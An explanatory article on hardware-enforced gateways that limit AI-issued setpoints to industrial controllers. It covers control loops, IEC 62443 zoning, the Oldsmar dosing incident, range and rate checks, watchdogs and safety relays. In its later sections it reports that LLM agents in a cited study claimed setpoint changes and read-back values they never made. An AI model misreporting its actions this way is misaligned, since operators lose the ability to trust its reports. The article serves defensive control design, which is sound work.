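# Hardware-enforced gateways between AI systems and industrial controllers

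## Industrial controllers, setpoints and the boundary between IT and OT

A hardware-enforced gateway sits between an AI system and the controllers of an industrial plant, and passes on only commands that fall within limits held in its hardware or firmware. These commands change setpoints, the target values, such as a temperature or a chemical dose, that controllers try to hold. Waterworks, refineries and power stations all use setpoints, and an AI system can reduce a plant's running costs by adjusting them. The gateway is there in case the AI system gets a setpoint wrong or somebody else takes control of that system.

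### One control loop

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a control loop as having three parts. A sensor measures some property of a process, a controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, and an actuator (a valve, a motor, a switch) changes the process. The controller is often a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives equipment in a fixed, repeating cycle.

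Take an invented example, a tank of liquid that steam keeps warm. A thermometer sends the temperature to the PLC. The PLC subtracts it from the setpoint, and the difference is the error, e. From the error the PLC works out how far to open the steam valve, sends that figure to the valve and starts again. Most industrial loops use some version of one formula, proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

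valve opening = b + Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here b is a resting position. Engineers choose the three K constants when they tune the loop. The Kp term responds to the present error, the Ki term to error accumulated over time, and the Kd term to how fast the error is changing.

Suppose that a valve opening of 40% holds the tank at 60 °C, and that Kp is 5 percentage points per degree. With the setpoint at 60 °C, the error is zero and the valve stays at 40%. If someone raises the setpoint to 70 °C, the error jumps to 10 degrees while the liquid is still at 60 °C, so the Kp term adds 50 points and the valve moves to 90%. As the liquid warms, the error shrinks and the valve starts to close. It settles above 40% because a hotter tank loses more heat, and the Ki term adds the extra steam needed to bring the error to zero. Had the new setpoint been 80 °C, the formula would have given 140%, and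 on the Kp term alone the valve would have stayed fully open until the tank reached 68 °C.

The size of a setpoint change determines how hard the equipment works at first, as well as where the process ends up. The loop does not check whether the new setpoint is sensible unless engineers have programmed it to, so a PLC that is working correctly will bring the tank to a damaging temperature as accurately as to the right one.

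Operators enter some setpoints at a screen called a human-machine interface. In nested loops, the output of one loop becomes the setpoint of another, so a single wrong value near the top can spread to several controllers below.

### PLCs, distributed control systems and safety systems

A PLC can run a small installation by itself, often with no central server and little human involvement. A large continuous process, such as a refinery or a chemical works, more often has a distributed control system (DCS), a plant-wide set of linked controllers and operator stations. The two differ mainly in scope, since PLCs often serve as the local controllers inside a DCS. Stouffer and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects data from them. Pipelines, power grids and other scattered equipment use a related system, supervisory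 control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls remote sites at intervals of, for example, 5 or 60 seconds and can send them new setpoints. Computers were therefore sending setpoints to other computers long before anyone proposed that an AI system should do it, and using an AI system changes how the supervisory computer determines those setpoints.

All of this is normal control, which runs continuously and aims at a target. A safety instrumented system (SIS) acts only when a measurement crosses a preset threshold, using sensors, logic and final devices to bring the process to a safe state. The tank might have a second thermometer, wired to separate logic that shuts a second steam valve at 90 °C. The SIS must still work when normal control has failed, so designers traditionally kept it physically and logically separate from everything else. Some newer products combine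 control and safety functions or let the two exchange data, which is convenient but gives up some of that separation.

The safe state depends on the process. Shutting off steam makes the tank safe, but shutting off the cooling pump of a hot reactor would make the reactor more dangerous.

An SIS also doesn't prevent every harmful setpoint, because its designers choose thresholds for dangerous events that they have identified in advance. If an AI system sets the tank to 85 °C and the product spoils at 75 °C, the SIS does not act and the plant loses the batch. A gateway that permits a narrower range of setpoints can block some of the harmful values between the normal operating point and the emergency threshold.

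### Where IT ends and OT begins

The equipment described so far is operational technology (OT), which monitors and moves physical things. Information technology (IT) handles business data. The two increasingly use the same networks and operating systems but are run differently. A server restart is usually tolerable in an office but often not in a continuous process, and Stouffer and colleagues note that OT staff may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. They estimate that typical IT components last three to five years, while OT components often last 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer. Software updates reach OT slowly because both the vendor and the plant need to test them first, and many older controllers lack encryption, error logging or password protection.

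An AI system belongs on the IT side of this divide because its owners retrain it, patch it and move it to new hardware. The controller connected to it may predate large language models and may accept any well-formed command it receives.

Plants commonly organise their IT and OT with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels from 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, assigns typical uses of AI to these levels.

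| Level | Equipment | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local tasks such as detecting anomalies or balancing loads |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line: DCS, SCADA, operator screens | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision, including historians (databases of past readings) | Predicting maintenance, recommending actions to operators |
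| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business processes, analysis of OT data alongside IT data |

Predictive models mostly work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. None of CISA's examples has an AI system at level 2 or above sending setpoints down to the controllers. An optimiser that does so will tend to run at level 3 or higher, where the historical data and computing power are, while the values it changes are at levels 1 and 2. Its commands must pass down through boundaries that exist largely to stop such traffic. Stouffer and colleagues recommend firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a level 4 machine never connects directly to anything at level 2 or below.

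### Zones, conduits and trust domains

The Purdue model gives a rough layout of a plant, and the IEC 62443 series of security standards offers a more flexible way to divide it. IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), the part of the series on risk assessment, defines a zone as a grouping of assets based on risk or on criteria such as criticality, function, location, required access or responsible organisation. It defines a conduit as a grouping of communication channels with common security requirements that connects two or more zones. The American edition, published by the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2020), defines a conduit in the same words. The standard has requirements for separating business equipment from control equipment, and for separating safety-related equipment. The plant's engineers then assess the risk of each zone and conduit and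 set a target security level for it.

Under this scheme, the AI host belongs in one zone and the PLC in another, and the gateway guards the conduit between them. In practice, the PLC may have many other conduits, and the gateway cannot block commands that arrive through those. ISAGCA's *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a guest post for an industry alliance, notes that a PLC can easily connect to ten or more conduits.

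Zoning also does not check the content of permitted messages. Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant that follows IEC 62443 should face little risk from AI embedded in its control systems, because its zones block any communication the plant has not explicitly allowed. This works well against an AI component that tries to contact the internet, but it protects less against an optimiser whose purpose is to send setpoints, because the plant has explicitly allowed that channel and it can carry a setpoint of 95 °C as easily as one of 65 °C.

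A trust domain is a part of a system under one set of administrators, credentials and security rules. It need not coincide with a zone. If the AI host and the gateway sit in separate zones with a firewall between them, but the same administrator password opens both, the two zones form one trust domain. Anyone who steals that password can send a bad setpoint and also widen the limits that should have stopped it. Stouffer and colleagues advise plants to keep separate credentials for OT and corporate networks, and also note that shared credentials occur within OT itself. A gateway needs its own administrators and credentials, and whoever runs the AI should have no control over either.

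### Reading, advising and writing

People who speak of "connecting AI to a plant" may mean any of three arrangements, with very different risks.

With read access, the AI system receives data and cannot send anything back. CISA gives the example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead from sensor readings and maintenance records. A wrong prediction may lead the plant to replace a part too early. With advisory access, the system proposes a change and a person decides whether to make it. In Food Engineering, Mike Carr of the security company Xona Systems recommends keeping AI tools away from production equipment and having a human approve any change they propose for critical infrastructure. The protection depends on the person's attention, and an operator who has accepted several hundred good suggestions in a row may not check the next one carefully. CISA also warns that staff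 who rely on automation can lose awareness of the plant and the skill to run it by hand.

An AI system with write access changes the setpoint itself. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent, built on a large language model, that may change setpoints on a low-humidity air-handling plant of the kind that serves industrial dry rooms. The plant is commercial equipment run by a PLC, and several research groups use it daily. Each of the agent's commands goes through a single write path, where software checks, among other things, that the value is in a permitted range and that no person has written to the plant recently. If the command passes, the software writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, whether accepted or refused. These checks are sensible, but they protect the plant only as long as nobody alters or bypasses the software.

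Hardware-enforced gateways are meant for AI systems that can write to controllers, and limiting the AI to reading data or giving advice is relevant mainly as an alternative. CISA and its partners prefer to keep a human in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

### Four ways to get a bad setpoint

The tank in the earlier example should stay near 60 °C. A command to heat it to 95 °C could arise in four ways.

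The model may be wrong. CISA describes how models drift, becoming less accurate as a plant changes its production and the incoming data stop resembling the training data. Language models can also produce plausible falsehoods. Or the model may be sound but its input data bad. For example, a failed flow meter may falsely show cold liquid pouring into the tank, causing the optimiser to compensate for it. A third possibility is that an intruder has taken over the AI host or manipulated the model through its inputs, and the command goes out under the AI system's own valid credentials. Finally, an attacker elsewhere on the network may have forged a command that looks as though it came from the AI host.

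Most defences deal with one or two of these. Better testing reduces model error, and redundant sensors reduce bad data. Cryptographic signatures can expose a forgery, but they don't help if the host is compromised, because the intruder can make it sign anything. A check on the value itself rejects 95 °C as out of range, whoever or whatever produced it. This is the main reason to put limits at the gateway. The limits only work if every command has to pass through the gateway, so a forger who can reach the PLC by another conduit can bypass them.

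### Safety and security

Functional safety deals with harm from malfunction, such as model error and faulty sensors, while security deals with harm from an adversary, such as intrusion and forgery. Bad data can fall under either, since people sometimes corrupt data on purpose. The two fields developed separately and analyze failure differently. A safety engineer can estimate how often a part fails and can expect that two unrelated parts will rarely fail at the same time. That expectation doesn't hold against an attacker, who can make both parts fail together when it will do the most damage.

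A gateway must guard against both model errors and intruders. If it enforces a limit of 65 °C but keeps that limit in a file that the AI host can edit, it will catch a model's mistake, but an intruder will change the file first. A gateway that verifies every signature but doesn't check the signed values will stop forged commands, but it will also let a drifting model overheat the batch.

Security and safety can also conflict. Stouffer and colleagues write that "any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Encryption adds delay, which some control equipment cannot tolerate, and a loss of network communication can trigger a shutdown. A gateway that locks the channel after a suspicious command, which a security team might consider prudent, becomes a hazard if it also locks out an operator who is trying to cool an overheating tank.

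## How a gateway checks a setpoint: a water-dosing example

On 5 February 2021, the setpoint for sodium hydroxide at the drinking-water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly went from 100 to 11,100 parts per million, or about 1.1%. Sodium hydroxide, or lye, makes water less acidic, and plants add it in small doses. Three days later the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, blamed a hacker, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). An operator had noticed the change and reversed it at once. The city manager, Al Braithwaite, said pH alarms would have alerted staff anyway. The sheriff estimated that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system, according to FOX 13 News' *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago could have been employee error*.

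A hacker may not have made the change. Staff could log in to the plant remotely, and *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory CISA wrote with the FBI and two other bodies, named poor passwords and an outdated operating system as the likely way in. The advisory now adds that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) reported that Braithwaite told a conference in March 2023 that the incident was a "non-event" that was over in two minutes. He said the FBI investigated for four months and concluded that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it.

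The FBI did not find evidence of a cyberattack, according to Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023), but it has not publicly blamed the employee. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* describes an early suggestion from WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, that someone with proper access may have meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and forgotten to delete the old zeros. Typing 111 in front of two leftover zeros gives 11,100. This isn't proof, but it explains the odd number better than a plan to poison the city does. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that its case was still open.

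Who sent the command makes little difference to the design of a gateway, since a plant that doses at 100 parts per million has no reason to dose at 11,100. Dale Peterson's *It's Out Top 20 Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), which introduces a list of programming practices by about 70 contributors, argues that a range check inside the PLC would have stopped the command. The location of the check matters because someone who controls the operator's screen may be able to bypass any limit that exists only there.

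### One command through the gateway

The gateway in this example is hypothetical. Its limits are invented, and its checks are taken from separate real systems. An AI system adjusts the sodium hydroxide dose at a plant that treats 10 million litres of water a day, about a third more than Oldsmar's plant. The current setpoint is 100 milligrams per litre (mg/L), which in water is about 100 parts per million. The incoming water is becoming more acidic, so the AI system requests 104 mg/L.

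The AI host's network session ends at the gateway. If a request passes the checks, the gateway creates a new message and sends it to the PLC over a second connection. A firewall, by contrast, forwards the packets it permits, so the PLC still receives bytes that the AI host generated. Because the gateway forwards no packets, an intruder on the AI host cannot send the PLC a malformed packet that exploits a bug in the PLC's network software.

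The gateway accepts one type of message, with fixed fields for the sender, the tag (the name of a process point, here the dose setpoint), the value, the time, a serial number and a signature. It discards everything else. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (Medam and Quinelato, 2026) presents a design for a similar proxy in a car factory whose suppliers connect remotely to old PLCs. Those PLCs use Modbus, a common industrial protocol, and execute commands from any sender. The proxy sorts requests by function code, the number that marks a Modbus message as a read or a write. It allows two read codes and denies four write codes and any code not on its list. If it can't parse a message, it closes the connection.

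In a second example, Medam and Quinelato describe a battery site where only control-room operators can write setpoints. But their rules don't check the value being written, so an operator's session could still send 11,100. They also don't test the design, leaving that to a companion paper.

Next, the gateway verifies the signature. An intruder on the AI host could produce a valid signature, so the gateway still treats the request as untrusted in the remaining checks.

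The tag must be on the gateway's list, which has one entry in this example. This check can refuse more commands than any other. In the live runs on the Korean air-handling plant in *Narrow and Deep*, agents sent 61 commands to the software safety layer, which refused 25, 15 of them because they named a setpoint that was off limits for the run. Most of these 15 attempts were reasonable, since 11 were for the chilled-water setpoint, which, according to the plant's own notes, should be adjusted together with the supply-air setpoint. The researchers had not told the agents which setpoint they were allowed to change, which probably increased the number of off-limits attempts.

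The gateway then checks the value. The permitted range is 80 to 120 mg/L, so 104 passes and 11,100 fails. The rate limit allows one change of up to 5 mg/L every 15 minutes, so the step from 100 to 104 also passes. With these two limits alone, the AI system could still go from 100 to 120 in four steps over 45 minutes. The gateway therefore also limits the combined size of all changes in the past 24 hours to 10 mg/L. Two full steps use up this allowance, so reaching 120 takes slightly more than a day, by which time somebody should have tested a water sample.

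Under the cumulative limit, a step up and a step back count as two changes, so a system that overshoots may have no allowance left to correct itself, and an operator has to do it. On the Korean plant, the permitted range for the supply-air temperature was 6 °C wide, enough to warm the test chamber by about 1 °C, but the cumulative limit of 3 °C allowed a rise of only about half a degree. Nine of the 25 refusals came from this limit, one came from the limit on step size, and none came from the range check. The values in those ten commands were all within the permitted range, so a gateway with only a range limit would have let them through.

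The gateway also checks the age of the command. An intruder who cannot forge a signature can still record a genuine command and send it again a week later. Instrumentation Tools' *#8 PLC Best Practices*, which reproduces the range-check practice from Peterson's list, mentions replayed packets as a way to put arbitrary values into a PLC. The gateway in this example rejects any message that is older than 60 seconds or has a serial number it has already seen. The age check needs a clock that the AI host cannot set.

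Once the command has passed, the gateway writes it to the PLC. A Modbus register holds a whole number without a unit, so the gateway may send 104.0 as 1040, and a scaling error could multiply the dose by ten. The range check is therefore safest when applied to the number the PLC will receive. The gateway then reads the register back to confirm that the PLC holds the new value. This doesn't show that the equipment has acted on it, but some field devices report that as well. ManualsLib's *Parameter description*, a page from a valve manual, lists a readback value for the current position of the valve stem.

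Finally, the gateway logs the command, whether accepted or refused, in a record that the AI host cannot edit. An AI system's own account is a poor substitute for this record. In at least four of the 14 runs in *Narrow and Deep*, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made.

### Rejecting a bad value or clamping it

When a value fails a check, the gateway can reject it, which leaves the old setpoint in place, or clamp it to the nearest permitted value. If the request is for 11,100, rejecting it leaves the dose at 100 mg/L, while clamping it raises the dose to 120, the highest the range allows. A request that far out of range suggests that something is wrong with the sender, but clamping still raises the dose in response.

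Clamping works better than rejection when the request is sensible but slightly too large. If the incoming water becomes acidic enough to need 125 mg/L, clamping raises the dose to 120 mg/L, while rejection leaves it at 100. Control engineers use clamps routinely. Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)* describes a PID instruction that clamps the setpoint and can also ramp it gradually towards the target, at separate speeds for increases and decreases.

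If the gateway clamps the setpoint silently, the optimiser's model uses a dose of 125 while the plant gets 120. The water responds less than predicted, and the optimiser may raise the setpoint further. PID loops have a related fault called windup. If a limit holds the output below the value the formula calculates, the error persists and the integral term keeps growing, so the output stays too high for some time after demand has fallen. A PID block described in a manual on ManualsOnline includes a correction for this.

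Under the practice on Peterson's list, the PLC can respond to an out-of-range value by substituting a harmless default, or by keeping the last correct value and logging the event. The worked example at Instrumentation Tools replaces any valve pressure outside 0 to 100 with 0. At the dosing plant, a sodium hydroxide dose of 0 would leave the water too acidic, so keeping the last correct value is better.

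For commands from an AI system, rejection with an immediate error message seems the better rule, because the system can then request 120 instead. Medam and Quinelato's proxy answers a refused request with a Modbus exception, so the client fails at once instead of waiting for a timeout. Error messages also reveal the limits to anyone who probes for them, which is how the agents in *Narrow and Deep* learned theirs. The limits therefore have to work even against an intruder who knows them exactly. Repeated refusals should also prompt a person to investigate; at the Korean plant, five in a row ended the run.

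### What the pump can deliver

The PLC turns the dose setpoint into a pump rate by multiplying it by the flow of water:

chemical (kg/h) = dose (mg/L) × flow (L/h) ÷ 1,000,000

Ten million litres a day is 416,667 litres an hour. At 100 mg/L, the plant needs 41.7 kg of pure sodium hydroxide an hour. At 11,100 mg/L, it would need 4,625 kg an hour, or 111 tonnes a day.

Suppose the installed pump can deliver at most 60 kg/h. A PLC with a setpoint of 11,100 mg/L runs it at full capacity, and the dose reaches 60 × 1,000,000 ÷ 416,667 = 144 mg/L. This dose is 44% too high, even though the setpoint is 111 times the correct value.

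CISA's advisory on Oldsmar recommends physical limits of this kind, such as the size of the chemical pump and reservoir, the gearing on valves, and pressure switches. The agencies argue that a small utility with little cybersecurity expertise can still work out its worst case and take physical steps against it. With these steps in place, they write, intruders who take over a sodium hydroxide pump could not raise the pH to dangerous levels.

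That depends on the flow. If the plant treats water at half its usual rate overnight, the same pump at full speed gives 288 mg/L, and at a quarter of the usual rate 576 mg/L. If the water stops while the pump is running, the concentration around the injection point keeps rising. A pump must be large enough for the hour of greatest demand, so it is larger than needed the rest of the time. The reservoir similarly caps the total. A reservoir holding 1,200 kg, slightly more than a normal day's supply, runs dry after 20 hours at full speed if nobody refills it.

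The gateway's 120 mg/L limit stays equally strict as the flow falls because it applies to concentration. But it relies on the PLC to measure the flow and calculate the pump rate correctly. If the PLC fails or an attacker reprograms it, the gateway's limit no longer affects the dose, but the pump still cannot exceed 60 kg/h. A plant therefore has reason to want both limits.

### Where a limit can live

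The same dose limit can take the form of a line in a file or a piece of machinery.

| Where the limit is | Form in the dosing example | Who can change it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Application software | A setting of 120 mg/L in a file | Anyone with administrator rights on that computer, often remotely |
| Signed firmware | The same figure, built into the program that the gateway starts from | Someone who has the signing key and can load a new version |
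| FPGA | A circuit that compares each request with 120 | Someone who can reach the programming port or the memory that holds the configuration |
| Analogue clamp | A circuit that keeps the pump's control signal at or below 17.3 mA | A technician at the panel, with tools |
| Pump | A maximum of 60 kg/h | A crew that installs a larger pump |

Application software is the easiest to adjust and to subvert. Many controllers and field devices have their own setpoint limits, which are harder for the AI host to reach, but engineers have to check what these limits do. GE Energy's *FVP 110 Fieldbus Valve Positioner Manual* gives factory values of 0 to 100 for the range and infinity for the rate of change, so the device doesn't limit the rate until somebody sets a value. That manual lists the rate limits as effective when a host computer supplies the setpoint, but a Rosemount flowmeter manual describes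 them only for the mode in which an operator types in the setpoint. An engineer who tested the limit from the operator's screen could wrongly assume that it also applies to setpoints from the AI system.

Firmware is the program stored in a device. With signed firmware, the gateway checks a cryptographic signature before running a new version, so an intruder on the network cannot simply load one with wider limits. The protection fails if someone steals the signing key or finds a bug that lets them alter the limit in working memory. An earlier release with a limit of 200 mg/L still carries a valid signature, so the gateway must also block downgrades to it.

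An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip that engineers can configure to act as a particular digital circuit. No operating system runs between the request and the comparison, and there is no program flow for an intruder to hijack. Burtsev, Passaretti and colleagues (2026) built an FPGA monitor intended for a medical scanner, described in *On the Design of a Slow Control Interlock System*. It compares measurements, not setpoints, with thresholds that the designers fix when they generate the circuit. It raises its shutdown signal within one clock cycle, or 25 billionths of a second at 40 MHz.

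Anyone who can load a new configuration can change those thresholds. Burtsev and colleagues load theirs from an ordinary computer over a USB cable, and the chip reconfigures itself in about 40 milliseconds. They consider the speed an advantage because regular reloading counteracts faults that build up over years of running. But if a networked computer stayed plugged into that port, an intruder could reconfigure the chip just as quickly. An FPGA limit counts as hardware-enforced only if the port is out of reach in normal operation.

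The analogue clamp acts later, on the signal from the PLC to the pump. Industrial controllers commonly drive equipment with a current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA), where 4 means zero and 20 means full output. On the 60 kg/h pump, the normal 41.7 kg/h corresponds to 15.1 mA. A dose of 120 mg/L at full flow needs 50 kg/h, or 17.3 mA. A simple circuit can cap the current at that level whatever the PLC outputs, and no network message can change the cap. Like the pump, however, the clamp limits kilograms per hour, so at half flow it still permits 240 mg/L. It can also cause windup if the PLC receives no signal that the limit is active.

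The limits that are hardest to change are also the crudest. Only the first three in the table can apply a cumulative limit or recognise a replayed command without much extra circuitry. The last two are the only ones that still work if the PLC is compromised.

### Choosing limits and changing them

A plant first has to know whether its AI system can write to the controllers, and many don't. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, in which 26% of operational AI deployments could send data or commands back to control systems. Respondents were unsure about another 26%. These deployments often combine an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the companies involved documents whether the combination can write to the controllers.

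Engineers then look for the values at which harm begins. Some come from equipment ratings, such as the highest pressure a pipe can bear. Others come from a hazard study, in which a team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if each flow were too high, too low or absent. Suppose the study of the dosing plant finds that the water becomes unsafe to drink above 160 mg/L and corrodes the pipes below 60. Records show that the plant needed between 85 and 115 over the past year. A range of 80 to 120 covers normal needs and leaves room for error, since a pump that delivers 5% too much would turn a setpoint of 120 into a dose of 126. The study also shows that the pump's limited capacity is not a sufficient safeguard, because the 144 mg/L it can deliver at full water flow rises to 288 at half flow, well over the danger level.

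Michael Hoffman's SANS report recommends rejecting values outside equipment limits and flagging those outside the normal operating range. It also recommends limiting how fast values can change and requiring a person to approve any change related to safety. At the dosing plant, a request for 118 could pass with an alert to the operator.

The rate limit depends on how quickly the process responds. If treated water takes ten minutes to reach the pH sensor, waiting 15 minutes between changes lets the sensor register one change before the next. The chamber in *Narrow and Deep* responded to a new supply-air setpoint with a time constant of about three hours, so a 15-minute wait there would allow a dozen changes before the first had taken most of its effect. Fixed limits cannot suit every state of a plant, but limits that change with the plant's state make the gateway more complicated.

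Changing the limits should require someone to turn a key or switch on the gateway. A remote intruder with a stolen password can't do this, and anyone who does must be on site, where colleagues can ask why. The key or switch should physically enable writing to the memory that holds the limits. If it only sends a signal to the gateway's software, an intruder who controls the software can change the limits without anyone turning it.

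Controllers already have similar arrangements. PLCs typically have a programming mode, and INCIBE's *Secure programming techniques for PLC*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, advises plants to restrict its use because it makes the program very easy to change. Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Function Blocks* describes instruments on which a technician must set a jumper, a small removable connector, before anyone can replace real measurements with simulated ones. The permission lapses at every power cut until the technician resets the jumper, so that an instrument tested with simulated data does not go into service that way. Automatic lapsing is useful because people forget to turn keys back, as staff had done at the plant hit by the Triton attack.

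The key controls when a change can happen, not whether the new number is right. Medam and Quinelato's rules for their own proxy partly address this. Every policy change goes through documented change control, with a record of the settings before and after. A scheduled check compares the policy file with a known good copy, and two people must authorise any change to the store of credentials. Another rule puts a policy on hold if it does not match the current version of the risk assessment, and they found no equivalent in the standards they cite. This rule would matter at the dosing plant if a crew replaced the 60 kg/h pump with a 120 kg/h one, because the worst case would double without any change to the gateway.

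This procedure makes changes slow, which is acceptable only if they are rare. If engineers set the range so tightly that it needs adjusting every week, people will soon leave the key in the lock permanently. Operators also need their own way to change the dose, with limits suited to human control, so that they never have to wait for a change to the gateway in an emergency.

### When the AI system falls silent

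If an AI host crashes, loses its connection or stops for an update, the PLC keeps holding the last setpoint it received, which may no longer suit the water. A watchdog timer limits how long this can last. It counts down, restarts with every valid command, and passes control to a fallback if it reaches zero. Suppose the AI system must send a command at least every 15 minutes, even if only to confirm the present dose, and the watchdog expires after 45 minutes without one. The controller then returns to a default of 100 mg/L and alerts the operator. If the AI system had left the dose at 120 mg/L, the water would receive 6.25 kg more sodium hydroxide over those 45 minutes than at the default dose, spread through 312,500 litres.

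Existing control systems have this function, called mode shedding. In remote cascade mode, a host computer writes the setpoint. According to a troubleshooting table on ManualsOnline, if the computer stops writing for longer than a set time, the block falls back to automatic mode, where an operator supplies the setpoint. Engineers choose the fallback mode in advance and decide separately whether the setpoint stays where the computer left it or moves to a default. Emerson's manual describes the same choice for an on/off output that loses a good input signal. After a delay, the output can hold its value or go to a preset one.

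Designers have to decide what shows that the optimiser is still working. *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a thread on a user forum for Emerson's DeltaV control system, describes a timer that expires if the remote value does not change. If that description is literal, the timer would expire even when a working optimiser is deliberately holding the dose at 100 mg/L. A timer that resets on any message could miss a program stuck in a loop, sending the same message forever. The serial number in the example message solves both problems because it increases with each command, even when the dose stays the same. Commands that the gateway rejects should not reset the timer.

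An agent's responses don't show that it is still sending commands either. In one run in *Narrow and Deep*, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes, while its responses reported five setpoint changes, four of them with read-back values. A watchdog that monitored commands would have timed out early in that run.

When the controller returns to the default dose, a drop from 120 to 100 in one step may jolt the process, so the controller should ramp down at a rate the plant can absorb. An intruder can also trigger the fallback at will by cutting the AI system's connection, so the default must be a dose the plant can run on for hours, though this uses some extra chemicals. If the incoming water has changed so much that no fixed dose is acceptable, an operator has to take over. If the pump no longer responds to the PLC, the remaining remedy is a relay that cuts the pump's power.

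## The safety relay and why protective layers must be independent

A relay is a switch operated by an electromagnet. Current through a coil pulls a metal arm, which opens or closes electrical contacts, and a spring pushes the arm back when the current stops. A plant can use a relay to cut off steam, a pump or an AI system without relying on any software. An ordinary relay can fail without anyone noticing, so manufacturers design safety relays to detect their own faults.

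### How a safety relay works

The steam-heated tank from the earlier example normally runs at 60 °C and has a second thermometer and a second steam valve for emergencies. Suppose the second thermometer is a thermal switch that is closed below 90 °C and open above it. While the switch is closed, current flows through it to the relay's coil, which holds the relay's output contacts closed. Those contacts supply the current that holds the second steam valve open against a spring. If the tank reaches 90 °C, the switch opens, the coil loses its current, the output contacts open and the spring shuts the valve.

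A cut wire, a blown fuse or a power failure also shuts the valve. Engineers call this design de-energise-to-trip. If the relay instead needed current to shut the valve, the plant would run just as well from day to day, but a broken wire would leave the tank unprotected until somebody tested the circuit.

De-energising does not cover every fault. If the two wires from the thermal switch touch each other, current keeps flowing at any temperature. A surge can also weld a contact shut, so that it stays closed after the coil loses its current. Designers therefore use two channels, each with its own thermal switch and relay. The output contacts of the two relays, K1 and K2, are wired in series, so either relay can shut the valve. Occupational Health & Safety's *Higher Capabilities for Safety-Rated Control Circuits* (2005) describes the same change to a machine's stop circuit, and adds a monitoring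 unit that shows whether the circuit still works. Without monitoring, one relay could weld unnoticed, leaving the plant dependent on the other.

The monitoring relies on force-guided contacts. In each relay, a mechanical link joins the normally open contacts, which carry current to the equipment, to at least one normally closed contact, which indicates the relay's position. Under IEC's *Electromechanical elementary relays* (2015), if a normally open contact fails to open when the coil loses its current, no linked normally closed contact may close. This must hold for the relay's whole life, including after foreseeable wear or breakage, and the mechanism must last at least ten million operations.

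In the example circuit in IDEC's *What is a force-guided relay?*, the normally closed contacts of relays K1 and K2 are in series in the restart circuit. If K1 welds shut, K2 still stops the machine. K1's normally closed contact stays open, so the start button does nothing until someone replaces K1. In a general-purpose relay, a broken spring can make both contacts conduct at once, which would give a false indication.

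Phoenix Contact's *Force-guided relay* notes that people often mistakenly call force-guided relays safety relays. A safety relay is the complete device, which may contain several force-guided relays and the monitoring. Many safety relays require a deliberate manual reset after a trip, according to AutomationDirect's *SRL Safety Relays Overview*. If the tank's relay reset itself, steam would return as soon as the temperature fell below 90 °C, and a faulty controller would heat the tank to the threshold again. The reset button should be on the relay's own panel, because a PLC that can send the reset signal can cancel a trip it caused.

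In a trade article based on interviews with vendors, Greg Rankin quotes one as saying that "hardware doesn't need a firewall." This is fair for network attacks on a device made only of coils, contacts and wires, but such a device can still be physically tampered with. Some safety relays also contain microprocessors and a configuration port, and plant operators have to ask the same questions about those relays as about the gateway's firmware.

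### Disconnecting the AI system or stopping the equipment

A safety relay can disconnect the AI system while leaving normal control running. Its contacts might carry the power for the gateway's connection to the PLC, and an operator could press a button to open them. The PLC then stops receiving setpoints from the AI system and returns to a default value, as at the dosing plant. Production continues less efficiently, so staff can press the button even if they only suspect a problem.

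Disconnecting the AI system does not reverse what it has already done. A setpoint of 65 °C remains in the PLC until the fallback replaces it. Disconnection also does not stop commands from other sources. If an intruder has loaded a new program into the PLC from an engineering workstation (the computer engineers use to write PLC programs), the control valve can stay fully open even with the AI system unplugged. And if the relay only signals the PLC to ignore the AI system, the disconnection itself depends on the PLC's program.

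A relay that stops the equipment based on its own sensor doesn't have these weaknesses. The thermal switches in the tank open at 90 °C whether the overheating is caused by a bad setpoint, a forged command, a reprogrammed PLC or a jammed control valve. Of the two uses, only this one protects against a controller compromised by another route.

The safety relay is also much cruder, since it acts only when the tank is already too hot to save the product. The tank keeps warming after the relay trips. If it heats by 2 °C a minute, the valve takes 30 seconds to close, and steam left in the pipes adds another 2 °C, then a tank that trips the relay at 90 °C will reach 93 °C. In that case, engineers have to set the threshold at least 3 °C below the dangerous temperature.

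A plant that needs both functions should use separate relays. The disconnecting relay must be connected to the gateway to open automatically after repeated refusals, but a similar connection to the relay on the steam valve would let a gateway fault interfere with the tank's last protection. *The Overlooked Industrial AI Race* (Foster, 2026) recommends a compatible division of work, in which AI stays out of certified control loops entirely and operates within ranges, rate limits and safe states that it cannot override.

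### Layers in different trust domains

Defence in depth means arranging protective layers so that whatever defeats one of them does not also defeat the next. For the tank, the separation could look like this:

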